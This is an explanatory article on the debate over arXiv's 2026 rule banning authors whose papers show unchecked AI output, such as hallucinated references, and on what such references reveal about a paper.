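# The researcher backlash against arXiv's 2026 rule on authors' responsibility for AI errors

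## What arXiv announced in May 2026

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online repository where scientists make research papers public before peer review, the process in which other specialists judge a paper for a journal or conference. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, the computer scientist who chairs the repository's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for a year if their papers showed beyond doubt that they had not checked what an AI model wrote for them. A reference to a work that does not exist would be enough. Many researchers welcomed the announcement. Others objected, some because it seemed to punish co-authors for errors they could not have caught, some because they thought a year too long for a slip, and some because they doubted that arXiv could apply it evenly.

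### arXiv and the preprint

The physicist Paul Ginsparg built arXiv in 1991. Papers posted there before peer review are called preprints. arXiv had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, according to its running count, *Monthly Submissions*. Dietterich told Nature that computer science now accounts for about half of submissions. Cornell University housed the repository for most of its history, until it became an independent nonprofit on 1 July 2026.

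Before a preprint goes up, volunteer moderators who specialise in its subject check that it is a piece of scholarship and is in the right category, but nobody referees it. Ginsparg calls this "career review". He told Singh (2025), who studies how AI is changing scientific work, that an experienced moderator could tell at a glance whether the authors knew their field's literature and methods. Moderators could do this because fluent, well-referenced prose used to take effort and some training, which it no longer does. Ginsparg described a hike on which his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes they had an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv, without having supplied any technical content.

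Preprints appeal to working scientists because they are fast. Journal review can take months, while a preprint normally appears within days and carries a public date, so its authors can show that they had a result first. Scientific American noted in an article on complaints about arXiv's moderation that even a few days' delay can be critical to people racing to announce a discovery. According to CERN Courier (2026), a magazine for particle physicists, arXiv has long been the main channel in physics, mathematics and computer science for circulating work before review.

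Reese Richardson, who researches scientific integrity at Northwestern University, argued in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that arXiv is arguably displacing journals and conferences in computer science and AI, so that having a complete paper there can itself confer status. A researcher shut out of arXiv can still publish in a journal, but loses the early date and much of the early readership. In a field that changes month by month, those early readers may be most of the readers a paper gets.

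### Why language models invent references

A hallucinated reference is a citation that a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, has generated for a work that doesn't exist. An LLM writes by producing a likely continuation of the text it already has. References are easy to imitate this way because they follow a regular format of surnames, year, title, journal and page numbers. If someone asks for a source on the cooling of neutron stars, an LLM can combine surnames, title words and journals common in that subject into an entry that is plausible in every part but matches no real publication.

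When people simply ask general-purpose chatbots for citations, the chatbots generate them from patterns in their training data rather than looking them up, as Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains in a guide prompted by the arXiv announcement. Tay contrasts them with academic search tools such as Consensus and Undermind, which first retrieve records of real papers from a database and give each a label. The model then drafts an answer using the labels, and ordinary software, which unlike the model behaves the same way every time, checks that each label in the draft matches a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the model has to try again.

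Tay ran 100 references from the two tools through an automatic checker. It matched 93 with confidence and flagged seven as suspicious, but inspection showed that all seven were real works. Although the test was small and informal, its result fits the explanation that a system almost never invents references when it has to fetch a paper before citing it.

Tay's sample still contained metadata errors, which are mistakes in the details of a citation to a real work. Fourteen of the 93 matched references had one, mostly a wrong year or the wrong journal. These errors usually come from the database rather than the model (Google Scholar, for instance, sometimes merges two versions of a paper), so a wrong year is poor evidence that anyone used a chatbot. A correct reference guarantees little beyond the paper's existence, since a model can cite a real work for a claim that the work does not support.

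*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, Zhenyue Zhao, Ginsparg and others, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other repositories. It gives what it calls a conservative estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 alone.

### Dietterich's five posts

Dietterich (2026) announced the rule in a short thread on the social network X. Much of the later argument depends on the thread's wording.

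The first post sets out the author-responsibility rule. It says that by signing a paper, "each author takes full responsibility for all its contents", however those contents were produced. An author therefore cannot blame software for an error. Every author is also responsible for the whole paper, even one who contributed a single figure and never saw the reference list.

In the second post, Dietterich wrote that authors who include AI output in their work are responsible for any inappropriate language, plagiarism, bias, errors, mistakes, incorrect references or misleading content in it. Nearly any fault a paper can have would fit under "errors" or "mistakes".

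In the third post, Dietterich wrote that arXiv had "recently clarified" its penalties, which apply where a paper shows "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors left the output of an LLM unchecked. The reason he gave is that, in such a case, "we can't trust anything in the paper". The penalty is therefore for failing to check. Under the second post, authors are also responsible for AI-written errors that a careful author might have missed, but nothing in the thread threatens them with a ban for those errors.

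Some press coverage missed this distinction. Times Higher Education combined the two posts, which made it appear that incontrovertible evidence of "errors, mistakes" or "biased content" written by a model would lead to a ban. 404 Media reported that arXiv would ban authors who submit "obviously AI-generated work". Under Dietterich's wording, authors would not be penalized for a paper drafted entirely by a model if they had checked it properly. They could be penalized for pasting in a single reference list from a chatbot, even if they had written the rest of the paper by hand.

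The fourth post sets out the penalty, a one-year ban from arXiv, after which any further submission "must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue". The peer-review condition takes away the main benefit of a preprint server, which is sharing papers before they have been reviewed. Dietterich gave no end date for the condition, and Ars Technica (2026) took it to be permanent. But Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later told CERN Courier that arXiv imposes it in "a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts it after three peer-reviewed submissions.

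The fourth post also doesn't specify who serves the ban. Read with the first post, it seems to apply to everyone who signed the paper, and Sigurðsson confirmed that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. The press called it a one-strike rule because a first offence is enough for a ban, but TechSpot reported that a moderator has to verify the evidence and that authors can appeal.

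Dietterich ended by giving hallucinated references and meta-comments as examples of incontrovertible evidence. Meta-comments are remarks that a chatbot addressed to its user and that the authors accidentally left in the paper. In one of his examples, the chatbot offers to revise a 200-word summary it has just written. In the other, it says that the data in a table is "illustrative" and that the user should put in the real numbers from the experiments.

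The penalty announced in the thread is the same for all of these examples, but some are more serious than others. The leftover offer to revise a summary shows that nobody proofread that passage, but the summary may still be accurate. The note about the table is much worse, because it means that the paper presents made-up numbers as results. Hallucinated references probably fall between the two, and how much they reveal about the rest of a paper is one of the main points in dispute.

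### What authors may still do

arXiv still allows authors to use AI tools to prepare manuscripts, as the trade magazine Research Information noted in its report on the thread. Boboris (2026), of arXiv's staff, repeated the point in October in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's official blog. Boboris wrote that authors may use AI as a tool to support their research, and acknowledged that such tools make some parts of research faster and easier.

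arXiv allows authors to use AI, but they must report any significant use of text-generating AI the way their field normally reports its methods, and they may not list an AI system as an author. Both requirements are older than the ban.

### What was old and what was new

Both duties come from a policy on AI language tools that arXiv published on 31 January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, when people were asking whether a chatbot could be an author. arXiv said it could not, because a program cannot take responsibility for a paper or agree to the repository's terms. The policy also included the author-responsibility rule, in almost the same words that Dietterich used three years later, and even then arXiv presented it as a reminder rather than a new obligation. Nearly everything in the first two posts appears in the 2023 policy or its later versions. However, "biased content",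 which is in Dietterich's list and on arXiv's moderation page today, is missing from a reprint of the policy made at the time.

Dietterich attributed the rule to arXiv's Code of Conduct, but a copy of the Code from December 2025 does not contain it. That copy is a general statement of values, with no passage on AI or on co-authors. Its closest passage commits members of the arXiv community to being honest about themselves and their work, following arXiv's policies and being "accountable for their own decisions". That is much narrower than being responsible for everything their co-authors did. The stronger wording, that authors "each individually take full responsibility" for all of a paper's contents, is on the moderation page under the heading for generative AI tools.

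Unless arXiv amended the Code in the months before the announcement, Dietterich cited the wrong document. This mistake does not undermine the rule, because the Code requires people to follow arXiv's policies, including those on the moderation page. The Code also provides for sanctions, either a warning or suspension. But an author who checked the Code in May 2026 to see what signing a paper committed them to might well have concluded that Dietterich had made the sentence up.

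The standard penalty was new. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already been punishing violations of its Code, but until recently had no standard sanctions for inappropriate use of generative AI. He said it was now publicising them as a deterrent. CERN Courier likewise described the one-strike rule as a matter of enforcement. TechSpot wrote of a "new code of conduct", which is misleading because authors had already been responsible for AI errors for more than three years.

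The parts of the penalty resemble measures already in arXiv's written policies. The Code provides for suspension. The moderation page allows arXiv to require some authors to establish a conventional publication record and to limit them to work that journals have already published, which is close to the peer-review condition. Dietterich added a fixed penalty for a specific fault, where penalties had previously been discretionary.

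arXiv was slow to write that tariff down where authors would look for it. The announcement came in a thread on X and not on a formal page of the arXiv site, as Tay observed, and a day later Ars Technica was still waiting for the organisation's leadership to confirm it. Dietterich's interview with Nature and then Sigurðsson's remarks in July settled that the policy was real and that it applied beyond computer science. Yet the moderation page, even in a version recent enough to include the monthly limit on submissions that arXiv introduced in October 2026, mentions neither the one-year term nor the threshold of incontrovertible evidence.

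Rising submissions put pressure on arXiv to act. The monthly total nearly doubled in two years, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 by Boboris's figures, and reached 42,000 in October according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv had already responded once before the ban. Since 31 October 2025, under the practice announced in *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after successful peer review because, as 404 Media reported, too many of these submissions were "little more than annotated bibliographies".

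## Who objected, and what they asked for

None of the three critics quoted in *Academics in Meltdown Now That They're Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (Wilkins, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, asked to be excused from responsibility for AI errors. Wilkins nevertheless described "a vocal minority of academics" who want to use AI to write original research while "remaining immune" from any hallucinations that end up in it. That demand would be easy to answer, because arXiv has told authors since 2023 that they are responsible for whatever they sign.

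### The three critics in Futurism's article

James Miller, an economics professor at Smith College in Massachusetts, replied to Dietterich on X, "So this means you expect every author to check every citation". He also asked what an author should do about a source in a language he can't read, or technical material he doesn't understand, when one of his co-authors can. Because his example assumes that at least one author understands the source, Miller was disputing how far responsibility extends among the authors, not whether they have any.

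A month later, Miller clarified his position to Grove (2026) in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, a feature for Times Higher Education. He compared a hallucinated reference to driving 3 mph over the limit, which earns a speeding ticket and "shouldn't mean the death penalty". He also agreed that people "should think less of authors who include AI-generated references". Miller may well be wrong about how small the fault is, but he accepted that authors should face some penalty and lose some of their colleagues' respect, which matters in academic life.

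Luca Ambrogioni, an assistant professor of AI at the Donders Institute in the Netherlands, called the rule "way too strict" because errors can slip in with any tool. He still blamed authors for leftover prompts, which he called "a mistake" and "sloppy", and for false citations, which he said were more serious. But he found it absurd to punish someone permanently for a single lapse.

Wilkins described the penalty as a ban of up to a year and left out the peer-review condition that follows it, so Ambrogioni's reference to a "lifetime ban" looked like an exaggeration to Wilkins's readers. The condition makes "lifetime ban" at least a possible reading of what Dietterich wrote, and Ars Technica had read the thread the same way.

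The third critic, Neal Amin, is a former neuroscientist who founded a biotech company. Wilkins quoted only one remark from him, that "this is what overreaction looks like and how gatekeeping starts". Amin was objecting to the rule's severity and to arXiv's role in enforcing it, and he did not say in that remark who is to blame when a chatbot invents a source.

Wilkins was more accurate about enthusiasm for AI, at least in Miller's case. Miller told Grove that LLMs can "already turn out better papers than many academics", and that the losers in academia will be the people who don't use them. But arXiv allows authors to use AI, so this enthusiasm doesn't conflict with the rule. Ambrogioni and Amin expressed no wish in their remarks to hand their research over to a model.

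### Four claims that critics could be making

Part of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". It can mean that an author owes readers a correction and has to live with the embarrassment, or that arXiv may punish him for the error. Dietterich's first post was about responsibility in general, and his fourth attached a ban to one kind of failure. A researcher can accept the general principle but reject the ban, or accept a ban for the person who pasted in the reference but not for anyone else.

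So a critic of the rule could be making any of these claims:

- Authors are not responsible for errors that an AI tool makes.
- Authors are responsible for those errors, but each author is not responsible for everything in the paper.
- Authors are responsible, but the penalty is excessive.
- The rule is sound in principle, but arXiv cannot apply it properly, or is the wrong body to do so.

A good answer to one of these objections may not answer the others. "You signed it" fully answers someone who blames the chatbot, but it only partly answers someone who says a co-author had no means of catching the error, and it doesn't answer someone who thinks a year is too long.

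None of the critics whom Wilkins, Grove and Nature quoted argued that authors are not responsible for AI errors. The economist Eric Rasmusen, whom Grove quoted in support of Miller, came closest. He wrote on X that a referencing mistake is "no big deal" if the scholar's discovery is correct, and that good scholars shouldn't waste their talent on getting page numbers right. He dismissed the error as unimportant but didn't say that somebody else was responsible for it. His example was also poor, because a wrong page number is only a metadata error.

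Some replies under Dietterich's thread were hostile to arXiv itself or critical of attitudes to AI, but none of these excused made-up sources. One user suspected that older researchers disliked tools they had never had, but called assurance about the integrity of data and references "crucial". Another thought it was a joke for arXiv to take this position when it uses AI to classify papers. A third complained that arXiv had been rejecting sound physics papers since long before AI.

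Far more critics, including Miller, held that each author can't be responsible for everything. Luis Pedro Coelho, a scientist who has worked in both computer science and the life sciences, objected mainly to punishing all the authors for something that some of them may not control. He made this argument in *A few thoughts on #arXivgate* (2026), though he repeated in the same post his view that scientific fraud should sometimes lead to jail. On Mastodon, an open-science advocate who posts as neuralreckoning made a similar case on behalf of students with no power over the final version of a paper. The mathematician Pierre Colmez remarked only that the rule would be "a lot of fun" in fields where papers have an infinite number of co-authors.

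Miller also thought the penalty excessive, as did Ambrogioni, Rasmusen and, judging by the word "overreaction", Amin. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, called it "drastic" in an essay for The Conversation, republished by ScienceAlert (2026). He thought it harsh to ban dozens or hundreds of co-authors because one of them had included a hallucinated reference.

Critics had different reasons for doubting arXiv's ability to apply the rule. Reese Richardson, the research-integrity specialist, told Times Higher Education that the number of cases could overwhelm arXiv's staff. Justin Angel, replying to Dietterich, guessed that arXiv would go easier on well-known researchers at privileged institutions, and added, "I aspire to be wrong." Bastian Rieck, in *Scholarship in the Age of AI*, thought the policy "right in spirit" but worried about whether everyone would get due process.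 Natalie Khalil, whose company Reviewer 3 sells AI tools for peer review, told Nature that arXiv was treating a symptom, because a banned researcher will keep working and publish elsewhere. Amin's worry about gatekeeping would remain even if arXiv enforced the rule perfectly.

### What the critics wanted instead

Few critics wanted arXiv to do nothing. Kovanovic supported some kind of sanction for reckless use of AI, and proposed that AI systems check whether each reference in a submission exists, with a person looking at any that seem suspect. This would catch many invented references before publication, but not a table of made-up numbers.

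Coelho asked that responsibility "flow to those who have the power to change things". He pointed out that in the life sciences, the corresponding author, who deals with the journal, gets more of the credit. In his own CV, he separates the papers on which he was first or last author from the rest. His argument suggests that blame could be divided roughly as credit already is, although he didn't develop this into a scheme for arXiv.

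Felipe Herrera, who welcomed the rule, made a more modest request. In his reply to Dietterich, he said arXiv would need a step where co-authors confirm that they are on the paper, to prevent misuse. This would protect people added as authors without being asked, but it would do less for the student in neuralreckoning's example, who knows about the paper but can't insist on reading the final version.

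Rieck wanted people to distinguish better between errors. He called citing a work that doesn't exist "highly problematic" and thought it similarly bad to cite a real work for a claim it doesn't contain, but he considered it harmless to cite a paper's preprint instead of the published version. Dietterich's second post makes these differences easy to miss, and Rieck had a point when he complained that the public argument had missed them. Miller's question conflated whether a citation is "real" with whether it is "accurate", and Rasmusen answered a rule about non-existent works with a remark about page numbers.

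### Who supported the rule

Supporters endorsed different things. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and writes about AI, endorsed the general principle. In a Bluesky post that PulseAugur's *Ethan Mollick* reproduces, he called making humans responsible for their use of AI "incredibly reasonable", at least in the short term, and added that autonomous scientific work would need different solutions. He didn't mention a ban or co-authors, so Coelho, Rieck and probably Miller could have agreed with him.

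Others supported the ban. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer told Dietterich, "Very good, please strongly enforce it", and Bruce Lambert called it "a perfectly reasonable and defensible strategy". In a post quoted by Nature, Valeri Kremnev, co-founder of the AI startup sci2sci, asked why arXiv was stopping at hallucinations instead of fighting low-quality papers in general. Anna Abalkina, who studies research fraud at the Free University of Berlin, welcomed the ban partly because she expected it to fall mainly on paper mills, the businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers. She also noted that authors could appeal. Some critics, by contrast, worried that the ban would fall on students and junior co-authors.

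Some critics thought a one-year ban was too short. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher who has reported suspected hallucinated references in education journals, told Grove that it "should be an absolute minimum". David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University known for his work on research integrity, wanted journals to retract papers with hallucinated references as well, even when the authors had made an honest mistake.

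The political scientist Scott Gehlbach defended the part of the rule that most troubled the critics. In a blog post, *On arXiv, LLMs, and What It Means to Put Your Name on a Paper*, he wrote that he has always understood putting your name on a paper to mean that you have verified every claim, number and proof in it, even if this takes days. That includes checking the papers cited in an introduction somebody else wrote. ArXiv's policy changes nothing for anyone who already works this way, and Gehlbach suggested that people who found it unreasonable should ask themselves what that meant for their earlier papers. Unlike most of the replies to Miller, this is a serious answer to what he had asked.

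Many people liked the rule's aim but disliked its means, so a simple count of people for and against it would not capture their views. Coelho, Kovanovic, Rieck and Herrera were among them, as was Richardson, who commended the effort to discourage what he called "AI-generated bullshit". neuralreckoning shared the anger at people who cynically generate whole papers, but called the policy extreme and poorly thought out. Sholto David, who finds manipulated images in published research, told Grove that arXiv's policy seemed "reasonable at first glance", but he thought universities should remain mainly responsible for policing their researchers.

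### How large the reaction was

The opening post of Dietterich's thread had 623,215 views, 4,163 likes, 692 reposts and 86 replies about a day after he posted it. Nature reported "a torrent of both positive and negative comments" and wrote that many researchers approved, but it gave no figures for either side.

Of eleven early replies, five welcomed the rule (Herrera's with a condition), five objected to it or to arXiv, and one asked a question. Beyer's reply approving of the rule had 219 likes, and Angel's reply predicting unfair enforcement had 140.

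None of this can show what share of researchers objected. Anyone on X can like a post, including people who have never written a paper, and X has no dislike button, so people who disapprove have to write something to show it. People who are content with a rule have little reason to reply. Likes on Dietterich's first post are also hard to interpret because it states only that authors are responsible for what they sign, a principle most of the critics accept. Wilkins may be right that the objectors were a minority, but he offered no count, and finding out would take a survey of arXiv users.

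The fourth post, which gave the penalty, had 207,132 views, a third as many as the first, which made the broad statement about responsibility. The fifth, which gave examples of incontrovertible evidence, had 67,403, about a ninth as many as the first. Views count how often X displayed a post, not how many people read it, but the gap is so wide that many people must have formed their opinion of the rule without seeing the examples that limited it.

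Commentators disagreed about which researchers were complaining. *Academia!* (2026), by a blogger who had never heard of arXiv before the quarrel, said that the economists "howled loudest". *That Discourse about Citations, You Know the One*, by an English professor who blogs as Calliope, placed the trouble mainly in the natural sciences. Miller and Rasmusen are economists, but Ambrogioni works on AI, Amin trained in neuroscience and Kovanovic studies learning. Miller and Coelho have both written with many co-authors, which probably explains more of their objection than their fields do.

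By November the discussion had moved on to arXiv's newer limit on how much each person may submit. Jones (2026) reported in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the limit had intensified the debate about protecting the scientific literature from low-quality AI output.

### The tone of the argument

Much of the anger was directed at Miller. *Academia!* traced the quarrel largely to his post, and Grove reported that people on X accused him of fraud and dishonesty, insulted his whole field along with him, and in one case called him a "pathetic loser". Another user suggested that Smith College review his tenure and promised to make a formal complaint to his employer. A commenter on Grove's article disagreed with Miller "fundamentally" and thought arXiv's penalties were reasonable, but called the insults inexcusable.

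Miller told Grove that the outrage really came from academics being "terrified" that AI could do much of their work better than they can. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't explain the objections from Beyer, who builds AI systems for a living, or Kremnev, who runs an AI company.

Calliope's post was among the angriest, and it is useful evidence against Futurism's account. Calliope called the critics' case "bullshit" but reported it accurately, as frustration at being "on the hook" for citations that a co-author had added. Calliope granted that it may be unreasonable to expect one author to check another's citations, but argued that this doesn't matter, because both put their names to a falsehood, and people who can't do the checking shouldn't put themselves in a position where they need to. Gehlbach had reached much the same view without the abuse.

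Coelho thought both sides had explained themselves badly. In his opinion, the critics' best argument was about holding every co-author equally responsible, but the way they argued it made them seem tolerant of low-quality AI papers and unwilling to take responsibility for anything. Wilkins's article suggests he was right about the impression they gave. Miller opened by expressing disbelief that anyone should have to check every citation, and many people stopped reading there.

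Coelho was harder on arXiv, which he called "wronger". He accused it of making a sweeping change while pretending only to clarify its code of conduct, and of wavering between a general principle and a measure for the most egregious cases. He argued that an institution must meet a higher standard than "a bunch of Twitter posters". His first charge is half right, because authors already had this duty but the fixed penalty was new. His second charge describes the thread fairly, since it moves from responsibility for "errors" of every kind to a ban for a few blatant ones without marking the change.

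A fuller announcement could have prevented some of the quarrel. Coelho and neuralreckoning both thought the peer-review condition would last for the rest of a researcher's career, but Sigurðsson's remarks in July showed that it usually does not. He also told CERN Courier that arXiv would not suspend every member of a collaboration of thousands, the kind of author list Colmez had joked about. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had asked under the original thread whether arXiv would ban him if a stranger put his name on an AI-generated paper. Sigurðsson offered reassurance on that point in the same article, ten weeks after Dietterich's announcement.

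## What an invented reference shows about a paper

Dietterich justified the ban by writing that if authors have plainly left an AI model's output unchecked, "we can't trust anything in the paper". If that is true of a paper with a single hallucinated reference, Miller's comparison with driving 3 mph over the limit is badly wrong. Otherwise, arXiv is banning people for a fault that may reveal very little about their work.

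### Kinds of citation error

*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) is an audit of computing education research, released in September 2026 ahead of a conference the following February. It reproduces a typical hallucinated reference, which cites a paper called "Exploring the Motivational Role of LLMs in Programming Education" in the proceedings of a 2025 conference. The auditors found no such paper in those proceedings or anywhere else.

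A reader can still find a work when its reference contains a metadata error. One reference in the same audit lists four authors instead of six for a brain-imaging study of people writing prose and code, but anyone who searches for the title will find the study.

A miscitation is a reference to a real work that doesn't support the claim it's cited for, as when an author cites an experiment on mice as proof that a drug works in patients. The reference list entry may be accurate, so only someone who reads the cited paper will notice the error. Researchers miscited work before ChatGPT. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 analysis in their field which found that authors did not always accurately represent the pass-rate studies they cited.

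People also garble references without using AI. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet, audits biomedical papers and gives the example of a reference listed as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". Someone had probably shortened the much longer title of a real paper about people with intellectual disabilities. A program that compares titles could easily mistake this for an invention. Reviews cited in the audit found errors in about a quarter of references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's news report *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026).

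Many references made by AI are part real and part false. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 hallucinated references, of which 13 seemed to be complete inventions. The other 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least some false authors. One gives the correct title, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) of a paper on AI code generation, but attributes it to three prominent researchers who didn't write it. A reader could find the real paper in seconds. But a person copying a reference is very unlikely to replace all the authors with other well-known people in the field, so this kind of error can be better evidence of unchecked AI use than a title nobody can trace. Dietterich's thread doesn't define "hallucinated references" precisely enough to settle whether this kind of reference counts.

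Because the cause is often uncertain, "invented reference" here means a citation to a non-existent work, whoever or whatever produced it.

### arXiv's inference

Dietterich went from the evidence to his conclusion in one sentence. Written out for an invented reference, the reasoning has four steps:

1. The cited work does not exist.
2. So nobody checked the reference.
3. So the authors did not check the output of an AI model.
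4. So readers cannot trust anything in the paper.

### Showing that a work does not exist

A failed search is weak evidence that a work doesn't exist, especially when a program did the searching. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, who works on information systems at Bakırçay University in Turkey, reported that 17% of the citations in 50 recent surveys of LLM research could not be found. A reader's question prompted a re-examination, and İlter withdrew the figure in November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear, so it had run identifiers together with the text that followed them. It had also mistaken scraps of tables for citations. Working from the authors' source files instead, İlter found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations the original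 program had flagged.

Denny and colleagues had a similar result in a smaller audit. They searched by hand for 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30, about one in fifteen, as hallucinated. Earlier in the audit, mismatches most often occurred because the publisher's own database had garbled references that were correct in the printed papers.

Even the publications that a tool ranks as most suspicious need a human check. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a Nature feature, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how the journal's news team examined the 100 publications that a commercial tool had ranked most suspicious out of more than 4,000. In 65 of them, the team found at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. The references were genuine in 22, and the team couldn't tell in the other 13.

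If a moderator searches the journal or proceedings named in a reference for the cited paper and finds something else on the pages given, they can be confident that the paper doesn't exist. A software flag alone doesn't justify that confidence.

### Whether anyone checked, and whether an AI was involved

Nobody can read a work that doesn't exist, so citing one, as Vainker told Grove, "says you're just throwing in references without reading the work".

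But authors can read a real paper and still end up citing an invented one. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes how a friend, rushing to meet a deadline, gave an LLM the full, correct citations for a paper and asked it to fix some minor formatting. The model added a reference to a non-existent paper and listed the friend as one of its authors, alongside some renowned researchers. The authors' original list was correct, but they failed to check the one the model returned.

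The board of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, suggested in a statement to Fortune (2026) that a false reference could also arise when an author gives an LLM a partial description of a paper and asks for a formatted reference. Something similar may have happened to Brett Duane, a dental researcher at Trinity College Dublin, whose paper contained a distorted reference to a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Duane told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped identify possible references and that the authors had verified all of them, but that a corrupted one got in during drafting.

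So the second step is too strong. An invented reference shows that nobody properly compared the final entry with the source, which is a smaller failing than citing something unread. It is still a failure to check, and the deadline story involves unchecked AI output.

An author may also check a reference and still not discover that it is invented. In *HalluCitation Matters*, a study of conferences on language processing, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found that Google Scholar listed a non-existent paper about "distraction-based attack prompts", so anyone who searched for its title there would have found an entry. Two of İlter's invented references have the correct arXiv number of the real paper they distort, so the link in each leads to a genuine preprint.

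Sakai and colleagues use cases like these to dispute the third step. An author might have imported a bad entry from a database or reference manager without using AI. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills and deliberate misconduct as other possible sources, and their audit could not determine the cause, according to Practical Neurology's summary.

The timing nevertheless points strongly to AI. Denny and colleagues examined references in papers published since 2021, and every hallucinated one they could confirm was in a paper from 2025 or 2026. The innocent explanations are also less plausible for authors who copy their citations from a database, because they have little opportunity to invent one by accident. The former physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons (2026) reports having copied nearly all the citations in their own papers from INSPIRE, which supplies them ready-made.

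The organisers of the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics rejected more than 100 papers they had already accepted, because human experts had confirmed that the papers cited non-existent works. ACL (2026) called this a violation "whether human-authored or LLM-generated", so the organisers didn't need to establish whether AI had invented the references. arXiv does need to, because its own threshold is what Sigurðsson described to CERN Courier as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". An invented reference that the author might have copied from Google Scholar doesn't obviously meet that threshold. The distinction matters much less to a reader deciding whether to trust the paper, since an author who copied a non-existent reference from a database didn't look at the source either.

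### How common invented references are

Most research on invented references measures how many there are. In their audit of arXiv and three other repositories, Yin and colleagues tracked the share of references that matched no known work, without trying to identify individual fakes. Some references had always failed to match, because of odd formatting or because the databases didn't cover the source, but their share was fairly stable until late 2022. Yin and colleagues treat the later excess over that baseline as hallucinated. By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical journal articles) and 1.91% on SSRN (a preprint server for the social sciences). Their estimate of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025 assumes that the trends up to August continued to the end of the year.

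Topaz and colleagues instead counted individual cases. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number in 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if it was missing from all four databases they searched, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in early 2026, up to 18 February. When three reviewers assessed a sample of 500 entries, the method was right 91% of the time, but the test didn't measure how many fakes the method missed.

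Topaz and colleagues' rate for the last quarter of 2025 works out at about 0.013% of references, roughly a twentieth of what Yin and colleagues estimated for the same archive in August. The gap is probably partly because Topaz and colleagues skipped every reference without a PubMed number, which an invented reference may well lack. Yin and colleagues count anything above the old baseline, whatever caused it. Both audits found a steep rise from 2024, so the increase is much more certain than the exact rate.

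Invented references are appearing in papers at computer science conferences. Sakai and colleagues used software to pick out 2,950 papers with suspicious references from 17,842 at six language-processing conferences, then checked those by hand. They confirmed invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% of papers to 2.59%. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two such references, counting real titles with largely wrong authors. At the main conference on computing education, Denny and colleagues confirmed 3 hallucinated references in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

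These figures are a reason to act against invented references. But we can't infer from the number of affected papers whether to distrust the rest of their contents, because a fault can be common in good papers or in bad ones.

### From one reference to the whole paper

When Dietterich said "We can't trust anything in the paper", he seems to have meant that readers no longer have a reason to take the authors' word for it, not that the rest of the paper is probably wrong. If authors skip such simple checks, he asked in his interview with Nature, "what else are they not checking for?" Sanders similarly asked Grove how we can trust authors to scrutinise their data if they can't be bothered to check their references.

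Hullman argues more directly that an invented reference is invented evidence, because authors cite earlier work to support their claims. Hullman would treat it as seriously as made-up experimental results. Authors who leave their citations to an LLM without checking them either don't understand the errors LLMs make or don't make it a priority to get the facts right, and machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to understand LLMs.

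One commenter on Hullman's post suggested a third possibility, that many authors regard citations as a formality. In health research, for instance, custom requires authors to cite a study of how much harm a disease does before they say the disease is bad. Many introductions fit this description. An author who leaves such citations to a chatbot may still be careful about everything they consider part of the science. That makes the failure to check them less alarming, although the reader still has to guess which parts the author took seriously.

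The NeurIPS board disagreed with Hullman, saying that the contents of papers with incorrect references are "not necessarily invalidated". Miller told Grove that relying on a chatbot for references is "not a sign that you're a failed or deceptive scholar". Rasmusen thought a referencing mistake doesn't matter much if the discovery is correct. All three points are true, but they don't answer Dietterich's argument. Readers usually have to rely on the authors to some extent when judging whether a discovery is correct, and an invented reference is a reason to rely on them less.

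How much an invented reference shows depends on the kind of paper. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, whatever is in the reference list. A reader of a paper based on interviews or laboratory measurements has to trust that the authors recorded them honestly and copied them correctly. In a review article, the cited works are the evidence. David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics, have argued that invented references in reviews can amount to data fabrication, as Naddaf and Quill report. Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers.

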